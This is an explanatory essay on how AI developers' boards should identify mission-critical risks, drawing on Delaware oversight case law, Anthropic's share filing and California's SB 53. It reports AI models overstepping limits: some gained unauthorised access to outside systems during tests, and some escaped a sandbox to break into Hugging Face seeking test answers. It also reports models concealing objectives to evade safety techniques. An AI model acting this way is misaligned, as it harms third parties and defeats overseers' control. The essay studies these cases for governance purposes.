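# How a general-purpose AI developer decides which risks are mission-critical

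## What makes a risk mission-critical, and why products with many uses make it hard to name

A mission-critical risk is one so central to a company's business that its board of directors must oversee it directly, because failure could disable the company or defeat its purpose. The standard example is food safety at Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice-cream makers in the United States, which had a listeria outbreak in early 2015. The company recalled every product, closed every plant and laid off more than a third of its staff, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people died, and Blue Bell came close to bankruptcy, according to the law firm Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). A stockholder sued the directors. According to Midpage's summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the stockholder alleged that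 the board had no food-safety committee and no protocol for regular food-safety reports, and that its minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go forward.

Blue Bell sold one product, so it was obvious which failure would ruin it, and the dispute was over whether its directors had set up any way to hear about that failure. A general-purpose AI developer, meaning a company that trains a model usable for many tasks and sells it through several products, first has to work out which failures could ruin it. The same model may answer a teenager's questions in a consumer chatbot, write and run code as an agent for programmers, and power products that other companies build through an interface. The developer also uses the model internally. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic,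 which makes the Claude models, has told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

The worst failure is different for each of these uses. A chatbot can give disastrous advice to someone in distress, and a coding agent can wipe a customer's database. A product that another firm builds on the interface can fail without the developer seeing it, and a model that helps to train its successor can damage the successor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, contrasts this range of uses with nuclear power, where the use is clear from the start. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) concludes that AI developers must anticipate and rank risks across a far wider field. A developer cannot simply drop the dangerous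 product, because the biological knowledge that speeds up drug discovery could also make it easier to build a weapon.

A general-purpose AI developer's products share a model, so a flaw in the model can reach all of them at once. Having many products therefore does not spread the risk the way it would for a manufacturer of soap, tyres and biscuits.

### Four senses of the term

Some of the difficulty lies in the phrase itself. People use "mission-critical" for four different things, and they seldom say which.

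To a lawyer, a mission-critical risk is one that a court would expect the board to oversee. Directors of Delaware companies have a duty of oversight, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They must try in good faith to set up a system that reports central risks to them, and they must act on its warnings. The Delaware courts have given no clear test for which risks are central, according to Harvard's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. Coleman and King, in *Operational AI Washing*, add that no final Delaware decision has yet applied the duty to a failure of AI governance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI might become mission-critical for companies that use it, such as banks that rely on machine learning to spot money laundering, when it turns from a tool into infrastructure. An AI developer depends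 on AI to that degree from the start. Its board has to decide which failure of the AI to watch, because AI is the company's product rather than a specific risk that directors can oversee.

By a mission-critical risk, an investor is more likely to mean one that could put the company out of business, and many of those risks have nothing to do with dangerous models. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, it warned that it might fail to secure enough computing power and that it depends on a few customers and distribution channels for a large part of its revenue (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the company's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and failing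 to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) identified another risk of this kind, the government's power to shut the company down.

Some developers also have a purpose beyond profit, and a risk can be mission-critical for them because it would defeat that purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company could fail at this and still be very profitable. For example, one of the dangers Nolan picked out from the filing is AI that concentrates wealth and power in ways that harm society, which would not necessarily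 hurt sales.

Governments and safety researchers tend to mean a catastrophe for other people, whatever happens to the company, and they judge it by scale. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a model, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A list of risks written for shareholders need not identify such catastrophes. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic had described the dangers to investors at enormous length and those to everyone else hardly at all. Anthropic's list is far longer than Meta's equivalent, which ran to 15,600 words by the count Mills published, but its length is a poor guide to priorities. A company selling shares has every reason to mention whatever might go wrong, so the list does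 not show directors which risks to examine first.

The four senses agree on some risks. Suppose a model gives an amateur the help needed to build a biological weapon, and the amateur uses the weapon. This would clearly be a catastrophe for others and would defeat any purpose framed around the benefit of humanity. The company might well not survive. Anthropic warned, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A court would probably also treat the risk as mission-critical, because it concerns public safety, developers have described it in writing for years, and California now requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Directors who had arranged for no reports on it would probably be in about the same legal position as Blue Bell's directors, though no court has decided such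 a case.

These tests give different answers about the risk of falling behind in automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, identifies "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. Failure to automate is therefore mission-critical if the test is the company's survival. Under a test of catastrophe, the danger is that automation succeeds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists automated AI research among the three threats that developers' safety policies most commonly cover, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. A court would probably regard the pace of research as a matter of business judgment and leave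 it to the directors. A test based on the company's public purpose supports both concerns, because falling behind reduces the company's influence over how the technology develops, but racing may lead it to build what it hoped to prevent.

So a board that asks its staff for "our mission-critical risks" and leaves it there may get back two lists that recommend opposite things.

### Misuse, loss of control and reputational harm

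Three candidates dominate discussion of what an AI developer should fear. They are not three of a kind.

Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with a model's help. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to Ortutay. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI developers give far more weight to deliberate abuse than industries such as aviation, which concentrate on unintentional failures.

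Loss of control is harm from a model acting against its developer's or user's intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Anthropic's filing contains a small example, which Mills describes. During cybersecurity tests, four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outsiders. One found a password and used it to gain administrator access, then collected further credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The episode meets only part of the definition because, although the models' access was unauthorised, there is no sign that anyone struggled to stop them.

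The larger version has no precedent, so a developer must judge it from tests and small incidents like this one. Anthropic's own account gives some reason to take it seriously. The company told investors that misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with the developer's intentions) by models used inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. It also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that, as a result, its ability to measure the problem "may decline".

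Misuse and loss of control differ in where the harmful aim or action begins. In misuse it begins with a person, and the remedies include watching for suspicious users, refusing dangerous requests and restricting access. These remedies help little if the user is an honest employee and the model does something nobody asked for. Many ordinary failures are neither misuse nor loss of control. If a model gives a patient the wrong dose by mistake, no malicious user is involved, and the developer can correct the model.

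Reputational harm is damage to a company from losing the trust of customers, staff, investors or governments. Nolan describes a current example, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order to federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company expects that it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, with customers delaying purchases or going elsewhere.

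Misuse and loss of control are causes of harm. Reputational harm is usually a consequence, and it can follow from either of them, or from a leak, a lawsuit or a badly handled apology. It can even follow from another company's failure. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A developer that lists misuse, loss of control and reputational harm as separate risks will therefore count some events twice. A biological attack would appear once as misuse and again as the collapse of trust that followed. But reputational harm doesn't always follow from another harm. In the Pentagon dispute, no model failed and nobody was hurt, and trust was at stake because of a deliberate decision that the company could defend as serving its public purpose.

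### Frontier safety frameworks

For most developers, the closest thing to a published list of grave risks is a frontier safety framework, a policy on which severe risks the company tracks, how it measures them and what it does when a threshold is reached. These policies use "if-then" reasoning. If tests show that a model could enable extreme harm, such as by giving real help to a novice weapon-builder, the developer must add safeguards before release, and if the safeguards fall short it must restrict the model or pause work on it. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such policies in late 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that, around the same time, Britain was encouraging developers to publish their safety policies ahead of its November summit on AI. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, turned an experiment by a few companies into general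 practice. There, 16 organisations, ranging from Amazon, Google and OpenAI to Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each voluntarily undertook to publish a framework before the following summit in France, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. METR counted four more signatories and twelve published policies by December 2025.

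These documents are useful evidence of what developers fear, but they address only one of the four questions about which risks are "mission-critical". The Seoul text concerns severe risks from "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems", and the Frontier Model Forum describes the frameworks as deliberately narrow, meant for harms that are large, credible, hard to reverse and made more likely by the model itself. They will not cover a shortage of computing power or the loss of a major customer. Directors who adopt their company's framework as the list of what the board must oversee have decided which catastrophic risks to include, but not which risks bear on the company's survival, legal duties or public purpose.

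### The order of the task

A board does best to start with the risks that a statute or the company's own charter already names, because those are not optional. It should then list candidates from every product and from the company's internal use of its models, and test each one against the same questions. It should compare its list with other developers' lists only after that, since a board that starts from those lists will miss whatever they miss. The comparison will still turn up risks the company overlooked, but finding the ones every developer has overlooked takes a separate search. The board should then choose only a few risks, because naming twenty as mission-critical would put off the decision about which matter most. It should assign each chosen risk to particular directors, with a schedule of reports and someone responsible for bringing them bad news.

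## What courts have treated as mission-critical

Courts have considered mission-critical risks case by case and have never drawn up a list of them. The cases arose when something went badly wrong at a company and a stockholder sued the directors for failing to anticipate it. The directors then ask the judge to dismiss the suit, and most of what lawyers know about mission-critical risks comes from rulings on those requests. At that stage the judge has heard no witnesses and must assume that the stockholder's specific allegations are true. A court that "found" that a board ignored warnings has therefore usually decided only that the stockholder alleged this well enough for the suit to proceed.

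### The duty of oversight

The Caremark case concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders sued the directors. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing. He wrote that directors could be liable for failing to oversee a company only if the failure was sustained or systematic, such as making no attempt to have a reasonable reporting system.

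In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a suit over a bank's deficient controls against money laundering and gave the duty the form it still has. Directors can breach it by setting up no system to report on risks or control them. They can also breach it by setting up a system and then consciously failing to use it, typically by disregarding signs of trouble that have reached them ("red flags"). Either way, a breach requires bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

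Most of these suits fail because the plaintiffs can't show bad faith. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, and nearly every charter does. No charter can excuse bad faith. The judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), known as SolarWinds after the software company involved, therefore treated an oversight claim as an accusation of disloyalty. Under this approach, directors risk having to pay damages if they knew they should be monitoring a risk and chose not to, but not if they merely handled it badly.

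Stockholders also face a procedural obstacle, because the right to sue belongs to the company and the directors control it. A stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must show, with specific facts, that at least half the board could not judge the matter fairly because those directors would probably be liable themselves. The facts often come from minutes and board papers, which stockholders can demand before they sue. If the minutes never mention a risk, the stockholder can use the omission as evidence.

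### Did Marchand raise the duty?

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell were accused of ignoring food safety. They responded that the company complied, at least nominally, with food regulations and that managers reported to the board on operations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports the court's reply that nominal compliance did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety. The managers had also decided for themselves whether to cover food safety in their reports. JD Supra quotes the court as writing that the duty of oversight "would be a chimera" if a board could rely on such reports where compliance was "essential and mission critical".

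Lawyers disagreed at once about how much *Marchand* had changed. Jones Day's lawyers saw no "sea change", whereas Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* took the view stated in its title. A few months later, in *In re Clovis*, the Court of Chancery read *Marchand* to mean that directors must exercise oversight "more rigorously" where outside regulation governs a company's mission-critical operations (Zeberkiewicz and Greco, 2019).

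The law professor Arlen (2025), in *Directors’ Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company’s Cybersecurity*, goes furthest and calls the result "Caremark 2.0". On this reading, directors must assign a mission-critical legal risk to a particular part of the board and require managers to report to that part. The responsible directors must set aside time for the risk, insist on hearing about weaknesses, and personally oversee the investigation of any possible violation that comes to light. For other legal risks, a board may do the bare minimum and leave the rest to managers.

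The judge in *SolarWinds* wrote that, even after *Marchand*, the lack of an oversight system does not itself prove bad faith. For directors to be liable, their failure to set one up must have been in bad faith.

These positions are closer than they look, because *Marchand* changed what a judge may infer from a board's silence but kept bad faith, not carelessness, as the test for liability. Directors who never ask about a minor risk have probably left it to the managers, which they are free to do. But if the directors of an ice-cream company never ask whether the ice cream is safe, a judge can infer that they knew they were neglecting their job. Calling a risk mission-critical therefore gives directors less freedom to leave it to managers, and both sides in court now argue over whether the label applies.

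### How central the risk has to be

Like Blue Bell, Clovis Oncology depended on one product. It had no drugs on the market and three in development. The most promising was Roci, a treatment for lung cancer in a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year. Under the rules of Roci's clinical trial, a tumour counted as having shrunk only if a second scan confirmed it. For the purpose of the ruling in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Slights (2019) accepted allegations that the directors received papers from June 2014 onwards showing that managers were also counting unconfirmed results. According to those allegations, the company kept telling investors that about 60% of patients responded, when the confirmed figure was about 40%, and it raised $287 million in September 2014.

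Slights let the oversight claim go ahead. *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Walsh and Mozal, 2019) describes it as the first to get that far after *Marchand*. Clovis's directors had spent hours in meetings discussing Roci's prospects and its competitor, but they did nothing about signs that the company was breaking the trial's rules. According to the law firm Snell & Wilmer, the court asked which warnings directors would have seen if they had been watching the regulatory matters most vital to the company.

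The argument for confining the doctrine to single-product companies rests largely on a remark in the same opinion. Slights wrote that the duty to set up and monitor an oversight system applies "especially" when a "monoline" company, one with a single line of business, operates in a highly regulated industry. The word "especially" does not limit the duty to such companies, and later cases support this reading.

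Boeing makes several families of airliner, military aircraft and spacecraft. After two fatal crashes of the 737 Max, regulators grounded the model and Boeing stopped producing it. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a suit against the directors to proceed, on allegations that they had failed to monitor compliance with aircraft-safety rules even after the crashes. The mission-critical matter was aircraft safety in general, and Boeing could not have defended itself by citing the aircraft that had not crashed.

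*Teamsters v. Chou* (2020) is more useful for a company with many businesses. A subsidiary of AmerisourceBergen, a very large drug distributor, illegally repackaged cancer drugs. According to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a March 2026 essay on self-improving AI, the board received years of warnings, including a Justice Department subpoena, and the criminal and civil penalties eventually came to $885 million. The subsidiary was a small part of the group, but the suit went ahead. As Arlen points out, the court looked beyond how much that unit mattered and asked whether the parent, as a pharmaceutical company, needed all its operations to obey health and safety law, given what regulators could do to the whole group if one did not.

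A 2023 ruling on Walmart's role in the opioid crisis concerned the company's pharmacies, which are one part of a broad retail business. Arlen counts the case among the oversight suits that succeeded, meaning that they survived a motion to dismiss. She groups it with cases in which regulators could have barred the company from selling to public health programmes. The court also doubted whether judges can tell which laws protect society's most vital interests. That doubt is reasonable, but it leaves directors without a ranking of laws to work from.

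Arlen finds that courts in these decisions treated a legal risk as mission-critical when the violation could damage the company's revenue for years, usually because customers would flee or a regulator would close plants, withdraw licences or shut the company out of a market. Less often, the violation could destroy something the company needs to operate, such as an oil company's main pipeline. A fine too large for the company to pay isn't enough on its own, because the directors of every small company would then have heightened duties under hundreds of statutes. The courts look at how bad the consequences could be and give little weight to how likely they are.

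A conventional risk register multiplies severity by probability, so it may rank a rare disaster below a frequent nuisance. According to Arlen, a court would rank the disaster first.

The McDonald's litigation of 2023 does not fit the pattern well. It concerned sexual harassment, and stockholders accused one defendant, the head of human resources, of both tolerating and committing it. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *2024 Caremark Developments*, read the court as treating employees' safety and welfare as mission-critical, and as also applying the duty to "key compliance risks" that are not mission-critical. Every large company has employees, so on this reading the label hardly distinguishes one business from another. The decision's more lasting effect was to extend the duty to officers, who must make a good-faith effort to gather information in their own area and pass warnings upwards.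 The court later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the complaints.

*Pettry v. Smith* (2021) is at the other extreme. The Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over FedEx's delivery of untaxed cigarettes. Cigarettes were a tiny part of what FedEx carried. If the company had lost that business completely, it would have kept delivering everything else, so the risk is hard to call central.

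A similar 2024 decision concerned Walgreens, which had programmed its pharmacy software to dispense insulin pens five at a time even when a doctor had prescribed fewer. The company settled with the government for $209.2 million. The judge described the problem as one of billing for a single product, well below what a board usually deals with. The directors had also responded to it. Weinstein and colleagues report that the audit committee met six times between April and October 2017, with an update on the investigation each time, and that the company later reprogrammed the system.

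The Walgreens and AmerisourceBergen cases both involved one part of a large health-care business and a penalty in the hundreds of millions of dollars. So the size of the business unit cannot explain why the Walgreens suit failed and the AmerisourceBergen suit went ahead. AmerisourceBergen's illegal repackaging threatened patients and the group's standing with its regulators, and the board allegedly did nothing. Walgreens' overbilling for insulin threatened mostly money, and its board acted, if slowly.

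### A central risk with no broken law

SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to its main product, Orion. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and the company's shares lost almost 40% of their value. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity.

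The Delaware Court of Chancery agreed with the SolarWinds stockholders that cybersecurity is mission-critical for companies that provide services online. The stockholders could also point out that the full board did not discuss cybersecurity once between the company's sale of shares in October 2018 and the discovery of the attack in December 2020. One committee heard a briefing in February 2019 and planned another discussion that never took place. The company had also used the password "solarwinds123".

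The court dismissed the suit anyway. Nobody had told the directors about the password, so they could not have ignored it in bad faith. Two committees had responsibility for cybersecurity, and neither was a sham. They failed to report to the full board for 26 months, which made the oversight system poor but did not mean there was none. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal for the same reasons in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023).

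The stockholders had also failed to show that SolarWinds broke any positive law, meaning binding rules such as statutes and regulations. They cited guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, but it covered what companies must disclose, not how they must secure their systems. A guide from the New York Stock Exchange was not binding either. How much to spend on cybersecurity was therefore a business decision, which the court was reluctant to second-guess. The court also thought the link between the board and the damage was weaker than at Blue Bell, because SolarWinds was the victim of a crime committed by hackers, while Blue Bell made the contaminated food itself.

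The court said that no Delaware case had yet imposed liability for a failure to monitor business risk alone, but that one could imagine an extreme case. It said it did not need to decide whether an oversight claim always requires a broken law, although later summaries often state that requirement as a rule.

Arlen explains why a broken law matters so much in practice. The stockholder has to prove that proper oversight would have prevented the loss. Directors who discover that their company is breaking the law must stop it, so the stockholder only has to show that they would have found out. But if the practice is dangerous and lawful, directors may decide that the profit is worth the danger, and the stockholder cannot easily show that better-informed directors would have acted differently.

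Judges applied the same distinction when they dismissed several cases between October 2023 and February 2024. ProAssurance, an insurer of doctors and hospitals, had taken on a larger client than usual and set aside too little money for claims. The court called this a commercial decision that went poorly. At Skechers, a shoe company, executives used the corporate jets for personal trips, and a board committee asked for a policy that managers never wrote. The court accepted that some risks are so large that doing nothing is evidence of bad faith, but it did not count private flights at a company with billions in revenue as one of those risks. In a case involving Segway, the court added that officers, like directors, are liable only for bad faith.

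Weinstein and colleagues doubt that these cases mark a retreat, because none had terrible facts. They cite a December 2023 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against AmerisourceBergen's directors over opioids. The company had paid $6 billion over its role in opioid distribution. A lower court had dismissed the suit after a federal judge in West Virginia found that the company had complied with the law on controlled drugs. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the lower court should not have relied on another court's findings of fact at such an early stage.

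Very few of these suits reach trial, but one against Meta's leaders did. Stockholders alleged that Mark Zuckerberg and other directors and officers had let the company violate a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order on user privacy, which led to a $5 billion penalty in 2019. The trial opened in July 2025 and the defendants settled on its second day, so the court never ruled on whether they had breached the duty. Unlike the SolarWinds claim, this one involved a binding order that the company had allegedly broken. The product was software and nobody had died, so an AI developer can't assume that these suits are only about products like food and aircraft.

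### Misleading customers as the missing violation

Arlen thinks the SolarWinds stockholders should have sued over the company's lies to customers about its security, rather than over the weak security itself, which may have been lawful. Federal fraud statutes and consumer-protection laws prohibit such lies, and a company that makes false statements to government customers can break further laws and lose the right to sell to them.

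SolarWinds had published a statement on its website saying that it followed a federal cybersecurity framework and used strong passwords. But the SEC alleged that in 2017 the company had rated itself deficient in three of the framework's five core areas. The SEC also alleged that in 2019 SolarWinds checked itself against the 325 controls required to sell cloud services to federal agencies, and could show that it met 6% of them and had nothing in place for 198.

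On Arlen's account, a false statement of this kind becomes mission-critical if the defect it hides could seriously hurt customers who provide much of the company's revenue, and if those customers would leave when they discovered the lie. A company can repair a defect after an attack and promise to do better, but customers who know it lied have little reason to believe the promise. So directors would have to make managers compare what the company tells customers with what its systems do, and report the differences.

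The evidence that lying makes the damage worse is thin. Arlen contrasts SolarWinds, whose shares in January 2025 were 65% below their level five years earlier, with the hotel group Marriott, whose shares recovered soon after a huge data breach. But Marriott might have recovered whether or not it lied, because a breach matters less to people choosing a hotel room than to customers buying software with access to their networks.

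Arlen reasons that the public statement differed so much from the internal audits that the directors either knew about the difference or had not required anyone to tell them. But the court that dismissed the original suit might well have answered that not requiring a particular report is carelessness. Arlen's theory depends on judges accepting the detailed duties of "Caremark 2.0". Even if they do, stockholders could usually recover only the losses that the false statements caused, such as penalties and lost customers, not the whole cost of the attack.

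Still, AI developers should take the argument seriously because they make so many statements about safety, telling business customers how they protect their data and the public how they test their models. Arlen suggests that the reasoning would extend to companies that lie about the safety of products capable of killing many people. The nearest precedent is probably Clovis, where directors had papers showing that the company did not count its results the way it publicly claimed. Suppose a developer announces that a model passed the tests in its published safety policy, but the board's papers show that staff skipped some of the tests or changed the pass mark. Even if the model is harmless, the directors would have written evidence that the company was misleading people about safety, the subject on which its customers most need to trust it.

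### When every product runs on the same system

A developer with many products might argue in its defence that *Marchand* and *Clovis* concerned companies that depended on one thing, and that no single failure is central to a business as varied as its own.

A Stanford Law School essay reverses this argument. It considers AI systems that make lasting changes to how they improve themselves, get better at doing so with each cycle, and do it with little human approval. Such a system builds and maintains a company's products rather than being one of them. If ten product lines all depend on it, a fault can spread to all ten at once, which leaves the company more exposed than one with a single product. The test under *Marchand* is whether a risk is central to the company's operations, and a risk in the shared system becomes more central as more products depend on it.

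No court has yet ruled on this argument, and Stanford Law School noted in March 2026 that nobody had brought such a case. Part of the reasoning applies to any model that several products share, whether or not it improves itself. The essay also warns that a system that rewrites itself can destroy the records managers need to check it, leaving the board with nothing to oversee. This is much less of a problem for a model that engineers train, freeze and release.

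The FedEx case is weaker support for the developer than it first appears. FedEx could have stopped carrying cigarettes and kept the rest of its business, but a developer cannot withdraw a faulty model from one product and leave the rest of its business unaffected if the same model runs its other products. When one model earns all the revenue, it makes little sense to ask what fraction of revenue a fault in that model represents.

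The Walgreens decision contains a better defence. The judge wrote that knowing about illegality "in one corner of a vast business" does not put directors on notice of a distinct problem in another. For an AI developer, whether two problems are distinct would depend largely on their cause. Suppose a coding agent deceives its users about what it has done. If the cause is how the company trained the model, the directors have arguably been warned about the chatbot as well, but not if the cause is the software around the agent. A court or board would need to know the cause before it could say whether the warning covered the chatbot.

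Not every shared fault threatens the company, which would survive a new model that made every product slightly too wordy. Directors can judge how far a failure could spread by looking at which products share a model, but they also have to ask how much harm it would do in each one. A tendency to delete files, for example, is disastrous in an agent with access to a customer's servers and irrelevant in a chatbot without such access.

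SolarWinds's Orion product brought in 45% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2020 and, once corrupted, carried the attack to thousands of customers. The court agreed that the risk was mission-critical, but the stockholders still lost. A stockholder who persuaded a judge of the whole shared-system argument would therefore establish only that the risk was mission-critical, which was the least disputed point in SolarWinds. The stockholder would still need to show bad faith and, very likely, a violation of law.

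Stanford Law School advises a company's lawyers to present the controllability of self-improving AI to the board as a safety and legal compliance issue, because a court would probably leave an "efficiency project" to the directors' judgment. It thinks the case for liability would be strongest if advisers told the directors that a design would make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors approved it without asking for controls.

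### What a court would probably make of an AI developer's risks

The financial risks in a share prospectus mostly fall outside directors' duty of oversight. If a developer signs enormous contracts for computing power and the demand never comes, it may go bankrupt, but its directors will have made the same sort of mistake as ProAssurance's directors. They would be foolish not to monitor the risk, but Delaware law is unlikely to hold them liable for the losses.

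It is harder to say whether courts would treat misuse as mission-critical. When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the developer can cite SolarWinds and argue that an outsider was responsible. But the opioid cases also concerned products that other people abused, and two of them went ahead because drug distributors and pharmacies have legal duties to control what they supply. Which comparison fits better depends on whether the law requires the developer to guard against the misuse in question. California's and New York's statutes on advanced AI have begun to impose duties on the largest developers, which makes their position somewhat less like that of a hacked software company and more like that of a drug distributor. Breaching such a statute would not by itself prove bad faith, as Stanford Law School says of the California law, but it would make it much harder for directors to call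 the matter a business judgment.

If a model does serious damage that nobody asked for, the closest comparison is Boeing, because the company's own product failed and there is no outside criminal to blame. Boeing's directors, however, faced extensive aviation rules and two crashes that nobody could overlook. An AI developer's directors have fewer binding rules to follow and are more likely to be warned by a paragraph in a test report. A court would want to know whether that paragraph reached the board. If it did, and the directors approved the release without asking about it, a stockholder suing them would have the kind of evidence that was missing in SolarWinds.

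## What statutes, codes and company charters name

The binding rules an AI developer's directors face are few and recent. California's statute on advanced AI took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them since August 2026. Each set of rules describes particular dangers, so a board can start from lists that legislators and regulators have drawn up. The lists are short and leave out at least one kind of harm over which a state is already suing.

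### California's definition of catastrophe

The California statute SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A danger counts as a "catastrophic risk" only if it is both large enough and of a listed kind. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

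- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The number 50 is a political choice. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Californian definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. A developer's bankruptcy would therefore not in itself be a catastrophe under the statute, and a developer could contribute to a catastrophe without losing money.

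A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

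The statute's whistleblower clause also matters to directors. It requires large developers to give their safety staff an anonymous way to report a violation of the statute, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any director accused in the report. The SolarWinds directors escaped liability partly because nobody had told them about the company's weak password. Directors of a large AI developer will find that defence harder to use if an employee has put the warning in writing and the law required the company to pass it on.

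### A cyberattack that California's law may not have covered

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a July 2026 incident that showed how narrow this category is. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the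 answers to the test.

KQED reported that OpenAI did not have to tell the state, because nobody had died or been injured and because the law excludes safety evaluations of this sort. The first reason is right for most of the statute's categories. A late round of amendments narrowed some of them to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The second reason is too broad, because the statute excludes evaluations from only one category, which requires no injury. That category covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. A lawyer could argue either way about whether breaking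 out of a sandbox amounts to deceiving the developer.

Even if the incident was not reportable, a board should still treat the risks it involved as listed, because the models carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, and SB 53 lists both. The harm was far below $1 billion, but whether a risk is catastrophic depends on the harm it could cause, and the incident was strong evidence about that.

### New York, and the threat of federal pre-emption

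Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, bring the act into line with California's statute. They take effect on January 1, 2027, so the act is not yet in force in December 2026.

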